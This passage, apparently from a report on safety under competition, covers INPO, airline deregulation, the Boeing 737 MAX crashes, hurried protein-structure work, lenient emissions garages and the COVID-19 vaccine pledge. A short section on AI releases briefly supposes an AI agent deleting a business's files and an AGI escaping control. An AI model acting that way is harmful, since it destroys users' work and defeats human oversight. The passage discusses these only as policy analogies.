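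The newcomers have less to lose than the established companies because most have no working reactors that someone else's accident could shut down. They may also distrust a body run by their larger competitors. Devanney, a critic of INPO, argues that the big power companies control it and have no wish to help new rivals. He also says that a plant's dues are about as high as its liability insurance premium, and that INPO has no reason to weigh the cost of its demands. INPO replies that its methods save money by preventing shutdowns, but a company that has never run a reactor has not yet seen those savings.

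The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often. Nieh justifies the change partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, which INPO helped build with the regulator's backing.

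## Airlines: safety under price competition

American airlines have to follow common safety rules while competing hard for the same passengers, whereas most American power companies still had local monopolies when they began inspecting one another. Airlines choose their own fares, routes and timetables, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets minimum standards for their aircraft, crews and maintenance.

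### What happened after 1978

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled US airline fares and routes. Airlines could not undercut one another, so they competed on service. The government removed these controls in stages between 1978 and 1983 and left the FAA's safety rules in force. Critics feared that price competition would push airlines to keep lowering their safety standards. Passengers can compare fares but cannot tell whether a mechanic has replaced a worn part, so an airline that needed to save money might cut maintenance first.

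Airline accidents fell after deregulation, but they had already been falling for decades. Nancy Rose's review *Fear of Flying?* (1991) reports that large airlines had 54 percent fewer accidents per flight in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage 1999) reports that accidents per flight fell by 8.2 percent a year during the 1970s. At that rate, any ten years would have about 57 percent fewer accidents per flight than the ten years before them, even without deregulation. To judge how deregulation affected safety, we need to know whether accidents fell as fast as they would have without it.

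Rose fitted a trend to the years 1955 to 1977 and extended it. Accident rates after 1978 stayed close to the line, although those for 1987 to 1990 were slightly above it. Savage fitted his trend to 1960 to 1978 and had data up to 1996. He found that the accident rate levelled off around 1980 and was far above the line by 1996. The choice of starting year probably explains part of the disagreement. Accident rates hardly fell in the 1950s, so a line that starts in 1955 falls less steeply than one that starts in 1960, and later rates are less likely to exceed it.

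| Average yearly change, large airlines | Accidents per flight | Passenger deaths per mile travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | −5.6% | −14.1% |
| 1970s | −8.2% | −7.4% |
| 1980s | −2.1% | −16.4% |
| 1990s | +0.8% | +32.8% |

The last figure for deaths reflects five crashes between 1994 and 1996 that killed everyone, or almost everyone, on board. Over the 1980s and 1990s together, deaths per mile fell by 4.3 percent a year, while accident rates did not change. Longer flights partly explain the difference, because most of the danger is in take-off and landing.

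Savage doubts that competition stopped the fall in accidents. Jet aircraft and better air traffic control had brought the large gains of the 1960s and 1970s, and nothing comparable followed. The Boeing 727 and the DC-9 were still the backbone of the domestic fleet in 1996. He thinks regulated airlines would have kept these aircraft too, because they worked well and fuel had become cheaper. Nobody can prove this, since we can't know what a regulated industry would have bought.

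The causes of accidents are a more direct test, because neglected maintenance should have led to more accidents that began with equipment failures. Rose cites a study by Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn, who found that such accidents fell by 71 percent per flight between 1970–78 and 1979–85, compared with 54 percent for accidents of all kinds. Another study followed 42 jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, the airlines waited longer between workshop visits, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. The airlines had apparently found maintenance they could postpone without harm.

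Lower fares also led some people to fly instead of driving, which is much more dangerous. Savage estimates that deregulation caused 9 to 12 additional deaths a year in the air and saved 200 to 300 lives a year on the roads.

### New airlines and small ones

Deregulation let inexperienced companies into the market. Between 1979 and 1986, a passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight was 1 in 11.8 million with an established airline and 1 in 870,000 with a new one, according to a study that Rose describes. The new airlines' higher rate depends on three crashes, and 16 of the 19 new airlines had no passenger deaths. When researchers counted all accidents, fatal or not, the new airlines did no worse than the established ones.

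A minimum standard also depends on enforcement. In 1996 a DC-9 belonging to ValuJet, a new low-fare airline, caught fire and crashed near Miami. Reports of irregular maintenance followed. ValuJet had to suspend its flights, and senior FAA officials retired or resigned.

The record of commuter airlines, which flew small aircraft to small towns, suggests how much a higher standard can achieve. In the late 1970s they were at least six times as dangerous as the large jet airlines. In 1978, just as price competition began, the FAA tightened its rules on their pilots, training, maintenance and equipment. Their passenger death rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Most of the improvement came in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, which the new rules addressed. But Savage gives more of the credit to the larger turboprop aircraft that airlines bought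 as traffic grew. If he is right, competition helped improve safety by bringing in the passengers who filled those aircraft.

### Profits and accidents

Industry averages can hide airlines that cut corners because they are short of money. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked for them among 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) with its accidents in the following year. Using the previous year's profit matters because accidents cost money, so low profit in the same year as an accident could be a result of the accident rather than a cause.

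Her model treats accidents as rare random events:

expected accidents = flights × e^(β × margin + other factors)

The other factors include the average length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, whether it flew in Alaska, and the year. She estimated β at −0.97. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, therefore goes with about 7.4 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million flights instead of 3.42. An airline with 100,000 flights a year would average one accident every 38 months instead of every 35. Earlier studies used only a few airlines and years, so it is not surprising that they did not detect a difference this small.

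The basic estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years. The same airline tended to have more accidents after its less profitable years. This weakens the rival explanation that good managers improve both profits and safety, although an airline's managers may change over time.

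The link between profit and safety seemed strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample and disappeared among the largest. The accident figures alone could not establish this difference, so Rose also examined incidents, which are hazardous events that cause no death, serious injury or major damage. Each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents among the smaller airlines, while higher profits went with more reports among the largest. Incident reports are less reliable than accident records because careful airlines may report more incidents. But if struggling airlines underreport theirs, the true link for small airlines is stronger than it appears in the reports.

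Rose suggests that size might matter because large airlines can borrow more easily in a bad year, the public may know more about their safety, and the FAA may inspect them more closely. If inspection is the main reason, a well-enforced standard stops financial pressure from reducing safety, and inspectors should spend more time on small airlines that are losing money. Rose could not separate these explanations with her data. The data also do not settle whether deregulation did harm, which would require knowing how deregulation affected profits.

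BYU, a university in Utah, reports that a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent deviation from an airline's profit goal went with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. Airlines close to their goal were the most dangerous, possibly because a small saving could decide whether they reached it. Rose's model could not have shown this pattern, because in it, more profit always moves the accident rate in the same direction.

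### Why rivals share warnings

There is only weak evidence that a crash frightens passengers away from all airlines, though people often cite this fear to explain why airlines cooperate on safety. The studies Rose reviewed found that demand for other airlines changed very little after a fatal accident. Rivals may even have gained about 1 percent in traffic for a month after the eight deadliest crashes. The airline that crashed lost more. Its shares fell about 1.5 percent in two days, and for crashes after deregulation, it may have lost 10 to 15 percent of a month's traffic, though that estimate is very uncertain.

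Airlines do share another kind of hazard, because they fly the same models of aircraft into the same airports. In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. The FAA then grounded every DC-10. Shares in other airlines that owned DC-10s fell 2.9 percent, while shares in airlines without them were unaffected. The FAA had made one airline's accident costly for others, as the nuclear regulator did in its own industry that spring.

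Pilots at competing airlines also face the same hazards. On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood what a controller's clearance allowed them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

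The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA removes identifying details, then publishes warnings that every airline can use. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally not impose a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots who don't report a violation can still be punished if the FAA learns about it another way, so it is safer to report an honest mistake.

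Since 2007 airlines have also pooled flight-recorder data and staff reports through MITRE, a non-profit that keeps their identities confidential. Each airline can compare its record with the industry average without seeing a named competitor's. Sharing does them little harm, because near-miss reports don't reveal next month's fares. They also give up little competitive advantage. In a later chapter, Savage observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety and that the main carriers offer much the same level of it.

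Reports prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's National airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between airliners and helicopters there since October 2021. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

### Pressure on the 737 MAX

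Airlines depend on manufacturers for much of their safety, and only two major manufacturers, Airbus and Boeing, compete in the market for large airliners. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. Boeing responded in 2011 with the 737 MAX, a version of the 737 with new engines, instead of designing a new aircraft. The FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967.

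Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX after a short computer course, without expensive simulator sessions. Boeing made this a selling point and agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training. Any new feature that pilots had to learn about could therefore cost Boeing money.

The larger engines made the MAX less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that MCAS was so dangerous in part because it relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming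 air. Boeing also did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA, and most pilots did not know it existed. In a 2013 email, Boeing staff planned to describe it as part of an existing function, to avoid stricter certification and effects on training.

Boeing employees also did much of the certification. The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of an aircraft, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf while the manufacturer pays them. In 2016, one of these employees raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation of MCAS. He did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed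 that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers about the test, and the law did not require it to.

### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the system that was moving the nose, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but left out the step that had saved the aircraft. The next day a different crew took off in the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

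The MAX stayed in service while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346. Foreign regulators had accepted the FAA's judgement that the aircraft was safe, but now they stopped relying on it. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the United States did on 13 March.

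The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with the A320neo, which it said had led to extensive efforts to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing production. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, Representative Rick Larsen said senior managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms. The investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. In an internal FAA survey, 43 percent of the employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much certification to industry.

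Other official inquiries were less critical of the system. In January 2020 a committee appointed by the transportation secretary found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, and it defended delegation as effective. In October 2019 an international panel of regulators had reported that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it properly, and that there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the agency. Some commentators put more of the blame on the pilots and poor maintenance at Lion Air, where a mechanic had fitted the faulty sensor the day before the crash, shortly before the flight that landed safely. But the sensor failure alone should not have brought down the aircraft, and all four pilots had flown 737s before.

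Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had met the rules. If so, the minimum standard was inadequate, because it allowed a design in which a single faulty sensor could cause a crash. Otherwise, the FAA had missed a violation. Either way, Boeing could gain from hiding what it knew about MCAS, and its own employees were the people best placed to reveal it.

### The rules since the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to document their safety assessments more fully and to examine how pilots are likely to react. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again that year, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors. It also required pilots to train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had tried hard to avoid.

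The new law required a modern crew-alerting system on any airliner certified after December 2022, but commercial pressure soon led to an exception. Boeing had not finished certifying the two remaining MAX versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and warned that it might cancel the MAX 10. Congress exempted both shortly before the deadline, on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

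Certification then took years. The FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7 in August 2026 and said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. The MAX 10 followed on 20 October. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) describes it as the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. The aircraft has an enhanced system for measuring the angle whose false readings triggered MCAS, and Boeing plans to fit the system to the rest of the MAX family. Boeing had developed the MAX to keep up with Airbus and had planned to deliver the MAX 10 in 2020. The delay helped the largest version of Airbus's A320neo family take a greater share of the market, according to Khaleej Times' *US regulator certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries*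 (2026).

A safe design still has to be built correctly. Each new aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it. The FAA took over issuing these certificates from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. Yet in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers had not replaced the four bolts that held it in place. FAA inspectors could not have seen that the bolts were missing in a final check, because a cabin wall covered the area.

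From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors took turns issuing certificates for some aircraft. Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* that an eight-month review found comparable results from both, and that the FAA gave the task back to Boeing on 20 July 2026. The agency said its inspectors would concentrate on finding risks earlier in production. The results are encouraging, but Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was checking their work against its own. The review is therefore weaker evidence of how Boeing's inspectors will perform when the company is behind schedule and the FAA is no longer issuing every second certificate.

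## Protein structures and vehicle inspections: what rivalry did to quality

Airline accidents are so rare that economists still disagree about whether competition slowed the improvement in safety. In two other fields, researchers could grade each piece of work instead of waiting for accidents, and in both, rivalry was associated with less careful work. Biologists hurried to publish their protein structures first, and garages passed cars that polluted too much because their customers wanted them to.

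### How to grade a protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape, and knowing that shape helps drug designers find molecules that bind to the protein. Researchers have usually worked out the shape by X-ray crystallography. A team grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and builds a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Spending more time on the crystal or the model usually gives a more accurate structure.

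Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied about 20,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Since the late 1990s most journals and funders have required scientists to deposit their structures there. The archive calculates or checks several quality scores for each one, so scientists cannot inflate them. Hill and Stein combined three scores into an index:

- the finest detail that the X-ray data can show
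- how well the model fits data that the team set aside while building it
- how many of the amino acids sit at implausible angles

The index measures how well a team did its work, regardless of the protein's importance. In most fields it is hard to separate the quality of the work from the importance of its subject. The archive also records when each team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the structure, which shows how long the later stages took. It does not record how long the team spent growing the crystal.

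Hill and Stein also needed to know which proteins would attract rivals. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure in its first three years, using only facts known before the work began, such as the protein's type, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They call this prediction the protein's potential. It explains only about 18 percent of the variation in actual citation rankings, but it identifies the proteins several teams are likely to want.

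### Why important proteins got hastier work

In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist chooses how long to work on a structure, m, to maximise

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [π × first prize + (1 − π) × second prize].

P is the protein's potential, and Q is the quality of the work, which rises with m. The first term discounts later rewards, and π is the chance of finishing first, which falls as m rises if there is a rival. Potential by itself does not change the best m, because it multiplies the whole reward. A scientist with no rivals would take as much care over an important protein as over an obscure one. But important proteins attract more rivals, and the fear of losing to them makes the scientist stop sooner.

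Even a modest prize for finishing first can make haste worthwhile. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication received 21 percent fewer citations. Suppose a team's reward equals the quality of its work if it wins and 79 percent of that if it loses. In an invented example, a careful team achieves a quality of 90 but has only a 20 percent chance of winning, while a hasty team has an 80 percent chance. The careful team can expect a reward of 75. The hasty team can expect 81 if its quality is 85, but only 67 if its quality is 70. If losing halved the reward, the hasty team would do better even at a quality of 70.

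The data broadly fit the model. Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. They counted two teams as racing only if the second had deposited a nearly identical structure before the first team's came out. Teams working on the high-potential proteins were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race, finished about two and a half months sooner, and had quality scores 0.7 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop that size would move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

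Larger proteins tend to get lower scores, but allowing for size, one sign of how hard a protein is to work on, reduced the estimated gap by only about 10 percent. The same lead scientist also tended to do lower-quality work on more important proteins, so the gap isn't explained by careless scientists choosing them.

### Scientists who did not need to be first

Structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to map as wide a variety of proteins as possible, provide a better check. They care less about being first, and they published papers on only 19 percent of their structures in the study, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. If important proteins were just harder to map, quality should have fallen as much for these groups as for everyone else.

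| High-potential proteins compared with low-potential ones | Structural-genomics groups | Other scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | About 2 months longer | About 2.5 months shorter |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.3 lower | 0.7 lower |

Hill and Stein attribute the difference of 0.4 standard deviations to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because the structural-genomics groups may also have felt some pressure to be first. On proteins of little interest, both kinds of team did work of similar quality. The structural-genomics groups also released their structures more than a year sooner on average, largely because they seldom waited to write a paper. Faster work was therefore not always worse, and quality suffered when teams cut their work short to beat a rival.

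A more direct comparison gives this conclusion less support. Structures that were actually in a race had almost the same quality as the others after Hill and Stein controlled for size. They reply that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and often do not know whether a rival exists, so a record of actual races measures competitive pressure poorly. This is plausible, but it means the case depends more on the evidence about potential and the structural-genomics groups than on observed races.

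Hill and Stein therefore also ran an experiment in which they varied the threat of competition themselves. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told some of them that a rival was probably working on it too. Those scientists expected to spend 11 months on the project, compared with 17 for those who thought they were alone. They also planned 3.4 percent fewer checks overall, and 5 to 10 percent fewer of the most substantial ones, such as repeating the main experiment. Scientists in other fields, from ecology to optics, mostly gave similar answers. But only about a tenth of the people invited replied, and they were only predicting what they would do.

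### The cost of doing the work twice

A rough structure may be enough to show what a protein does, but designing a drug requires more detail. About 35 percent of the structures from scientists outside the structural-genomics groups fell short of a resolution specialists recommend for drug design.

Other teams later replaced many poor structures with better ones, which recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing. But they usually had to grow new crystals and start again. In Hill and Stein's example, a scientist who could produce a good structure in a year publishes a poor one after six months. A second scientist then needs a full year to produce the good one, so the two spend 18 months on a year's work. Assuming each structure costs $120,000, Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971. Other assumptions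 about the cost of a structure widen the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

Their data end in 2018, and the field has since changed. In July 2021, scientists gained access to hundreds of thousands of structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*).

### Emissions tests in New York

New York State has a minimum standard for exhaust emissions and licenses private garages to apply it. The state relies on the garages much as the FAA relies on Boeing's employees, but a driver can choose among thousands of garages. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests that 11,423 garages carried out between 2007 and 2010.

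The tests read the car's computer, which records faults in the engine and the emissions system. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the faults just before the test or by plugging the equipment into a cleaner car of the same model. Erasing the faults also resets several self-checks, which the car completes only after a lot of driving. Cars built between 1996 and 2000 could take the test with two incomplete checks, but newer cars could have only one. Erasing faults was therefore much more useful for older cars.

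Bennett and colleagues could not see anyone cheat, so they inferred leniency from pass rates. They compared cars of the same make and model and adjusted for age, mileage, area and year of the test. Individual cars vary, but a garage that keeps passing more cars than expected is probably lenient. They then counted each garage's competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks.

About 7,000 of every 100,000 cars failed inspection. Each additional garage nearby was associated with 89 more passes per 100,000 tests, equivalent to slightly more than one in every hundred failures becoming a pass. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until there were five or six competitors. The effect was much larger for some cars and garages than for others.

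| Tests included | Extra passes per 100,000 tests for each additional garage nearby |
|---|---|
| All tests | 89 |
| Cars built 1996–2000 | 254 |
| Cars built from 2001 | About 0 |
| Established garages | 73 |
| Garages in their first year | 293 |
| Non-luxury cars | 107 |
| Luxury cars | No clear effect |

These differences make innocent explanations less likely. If garages in busy areas had just seen better-maintained cars, rivalry should not have mattered so much more for the cars that were easier to pass by cheating. Owners of luxury cars were also less likely to switch garages, so a garage had less to gain by pleasing them. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police departments and universities, had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby and, if anything, fell.

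Bennett and colleagues estimate that new garages responded most strongly to competition. With no competitors nearby, new garages passed fewer cars than established ones did, and they became more lenient than established garages only with five or more. The average garage had 1.6 competitors nearby. These estimates support a narrower claim than Bennett and colleagues' conclusion that new garages led the race to the bottom.

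By this estimate, competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over four years. Bennett and colleagues add that the cars that received them may have polluted as much as a million ordinary ones, but that assumes they were among the dirtiest on the road. They also acknowledge that they have not definitively shown that competition caused the extra passes, because garages choose where to open and busy districts may differ in ways the data do not capture.

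### Why drivers reward a lax garage

A driver whose car fails inspection has to pay for repairs and retake the test. If the garage passes the car instead, the driver saves that money, but everyone in the area breathes the exhaust. In New York, drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

Losing a customer was expensive for a garage. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, but servicing and repairing a single car could bring in more than $2,000 a year. A garage could earn something by failing a car and repairing it, but the car's owner could go elsewhere for the repair and the second test. Because garages could not compete on the price of the test, leniency was one of the few ways to attract customers. Bennett and colleagues suggest that the low fixed prices may therefore have encouraged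 cheating.

The state did try to enforce its standard. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some undercover, revoked the licences of 66 garages and suspended those of another 109. The following year, according to Automotive Fleet (2011), police arrested four New York City inspectors accused of issuing more than 7,000 certificates for vehicles they had never tested.

The stricter limit for newer cars seems to have worked better, since competition had almost no effect on their pass rates. This may be partly because most newer cars passed anyway, so fewer drivers needed a favour. Another remedy is to remove the driver's choice of inspector. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* reports a survey which found that 27 American states left inspections to competing private firms, while 11 ran the inspection sites themselves.

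### Who bears the harm

Rivalry can therefore lower quality when the prize goes to whoever finishes first and careful work takes longer, or when the buyer gains from careless work and others bear the harm.

Airlines differ from the garages because their passengers are on board when an aircraft crashes. Passengers want safety but cannot judge it well, which may be why some airlines short of money could have more accidents without immediately losing customers. Better information would help passengers choose a safer airline, but if New York published each garage's pass rate, it could help drivers with faulty cars find the garages most likely to pass them.

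Competition does not always have these effects. A 2023 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a Columbia Law School site, reports that companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. Injured workers are not the buyers, but their injuries can cost the company money through compensation, lost working time and staff who leave. A company may take more care to avoid harming others if it has to pay for enough of the harm.

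### How far AI releases are similar

A race to release an AI model resembles the race to publish protein structures. Developers broadly agree on which abilities are valuable, know little about their rivals' unreleased work and can gain customers by being first. Testing also takes time, and Hill and Stein's results suggest that developers will be most tempted to shorten it for their most important models, since those face the most competition. The results also support the argument from the formal models that narrowing the gap between winners and losers makes everyone more careful.

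But a poor protein structure mainly wastes money, and another team can replace it. A company can likewise correct many faults in a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that others have downloaded, and nobody could repair the damage from an AGI that had escaped control. AI developers also have no equivalent of the archive's quality scores, so outsiders would find it harder to tell that a company had rushed. And being first may be worth far more to an AI developer than to a biologist, since biologists who lose the race still get about four-fifths as many citations as the winner.

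The garages are a better comparison when a user wants something that harms other people. A customer planning a fraud prefers a model that refuses fewer requests, and an honest customer tired of unnecessary refusals may too. If one developer relaxes its limits, others may lose both kinds of customer unless they do the same. An AI company that can choose its own auditor is also somewhat like a New York driver choosing which garage inspects the car.

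Other AI failures hurt the buyer directly. A business whose AI agent deletes its files has good reason to change supplier, so competition may improve that kind of safety. AI companies can also compete on price and ability, whereas garages could not cut the price of a test. There are far fewer leading developers than garages, which should make them easier to inspect, although testing an AI model is much harder than reading a car's fault codes. A garage owner is barely affected by the exhaust from one more dirty car, but an AI disaster could ruin the company that caused it. Developers therefore have a reason to be careful that garages lack, though it is a weak one if they expect a rival to take the same risk anyway.

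## COVID-19 vaccines: a race with an agreed minimum of evidence

The race for a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020 resembled the race to publish protein structures, but far more money was at stake and people were dying during the trials. Yet the leading American and European companies promised not to seek approval until a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective, and those that reached the market kept the promise. Russia and China started vaccinating people months earlier, with less evidence.

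### How companies saved time

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *COVID-19* (2020) that a vaccine typically takes about ten years or longer to develop. Americans outside the trials received their first COVID-19 vaccinations on 14 December 2020, about nine months after human trials began.

Companies test vaccines on people in three phases. In phase 1, they give the vaccine to a small group of healthy volunteers, mainly to check its safety. In phase 2, they usually give it to dozens to hundreds of people to study common side effects and look for early signs that it works. In phase 3, they compare hundreds or thousands of vaccinated people with others who receive a placebo, an injection without the vaccine.

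GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how six companies shortened this process. They were part of the US government programme of that name, which began supporting vaccine development in May 2020.

| Step | Usual practice | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Before the first human trial | At least half of the companies ran some alongside human trials or used data from similar vaccines |
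| First safety tests on a small group | Before large trials | Before large trials, at all six companies |
| Review of phase 2 data before phase 3 | About 6 months at one company | 3 weeks at the same company |
| Large-scale manufacture | Mostly after the trials | During the trials |
| Safety follow-up before release | At least 6 months | A median of 2 months, with more to follow |

GAO concluded that the companies had generally followed the traditional process, though it had to rely on their word for some of this. To save time, one company did not look for the lowest dose that worked, and accepted that it might give people more than they needed.

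Companies followed volunteers for less time than usual before releasing COVID-19 vaccines, but they followed many more of them, so whether testing became less careful depends on the measure. Safety data for a new vaccine usually cover at least 3,000 vaccinated people, whereas Moderna's large trial vaccinated about 15,000 and Pfizer's about 22,000.

### Public money for doses that might be useless

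Much of the usual waiting in vaccine development protects the company's money. A company that makes millions of doses before phase 3 ends has to throw them away if the vaccine fails.

Suppose a trial takes six months and making enough doses takes another six. A company can deliver in six months instead of twelve either by skipping the trial or by making the doses while the trial runs. If the doses cost $500 million and the vaccine has a 40 percent chance of failing, making them early means an expected loss of $200 million. When a government covers that loss, the company can deliver in six months and still run the trial.

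By the end of 2020, the United States had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines, according to GAO. Companies could not release the doses to the government until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine. Pfizer paid for its own development, but it had a $1.95 billion order from the US government, which would pay only for authorised doses. Public money made it cheaper for companies to wait for evidence, and they could collect the main reward only by producing that evidence.

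The government also ordered from several companies, which gave them less reason to rush because coming second was still worth a great deal. Moderna received authorisation a week after Pfizer and sold more than $17 billion worth of vaccine in 2021.

### Nine rivals make the same promise

By late summer, Americans had reason to doubt that evidence would decide when a vaccine came out. President Trump wanted one before the election on 3 November. The FDA had already given emergency clearance to two COVID-19 treatments on weak evidence, the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine and blood plasma from recovered patients, and had revoked the first clearance. Citeline's *Pharma Stands Up To Trump Pressure With COVID-19 Vaccines Science Pledge* reported a new poll showing public distrust. Dyer reported in the medical journal BMJ that seven drug-industry chiefs had published an open letter at the start of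 September urging that "political considerations should be put aside".

On 8 September 2020 the chief executives of nine companies made a joint pledge, which Merck's *Biopharma Leaders Unite to Stand with Science* (2020) prints in full. The companies were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. Their chief executives promised to put the safety of vaccinated people first, to keep to high standards in trials and manufacturing, and to work towards a sufficient supply. The most specific of the four promises was to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after showing safety and efficacy in a phase 3 trial that met the requirements of "expert regulatory authorities such as FDA".

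The pledge gave no figure for how well a vaccine had to work or how long companies had to follow volunteers, and it set no penalty for breaking it. It allowed companies to apply on interim results. Signing required little of the leaders, Moderna and Pfizer, because they had been running large trials since July. But it committed the companies to meeting whatever standard the FDA set, so they could hardly object in public if the agency raised it.

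The nine companies also had something to gain from the promise. If one company's vaccine had been authorised on thin evidence and then failed, people might have refused the other vaccines too. A chief executive under pressure from the White House to apply early could also resist more easily if eight competitors had promised to wait. Nobody can tell whether any of the nine would have applied early without the promise.

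*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models how such promises can work. Two developers race, and one that ignores safety moves s times as fast as one that takes precautions, but has a probability p of losing everything. If p exceeds 1 − 1/s, the pair do better when both take precautions. But developers who copy whoever is most successful settle on safety only if p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. If p is between these thresholds, developers need some way to restrain each other.

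In the model, each developer can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer is slowed down as a penalty if it breaks the commitment, but not if it refuses to make one. Han and colleagues find that this arrangement makes developers behave much more safely between the two thresholds, without slowing them where the risk is low enough for speed to benefit everyone. The result depends on the penalty. The companies' pledge carried no penalty of its own, but the FDA could reject a premature application, and the company would then have lost the time it had hoped to save.

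### Why the FDA asked for two months

The FDA had set a numerical target in June. A vaccine had to reduce illness by at least 50 percent compared with a placebo, and the lowest value consistent with the data had to be above 30 percent. In October, FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) added requirements on safety:

- a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose
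- at least one month of checks for serious side effects in well over 3,000 vaccinated people
- generally at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group, so that reviewers could check that the vaccine did not make the disease worse

In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, FDA vaccine officials Krause and Gruber (2020) explain why they considered two months the shortest acceptable period. Side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks of a dose. The earliest antibodies peak within about four weeks, so protection that depended on them might begin to fade in the second month. A full licence normally requires six months of safety data, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had proposed three months of efficacy data for its emergency listing.

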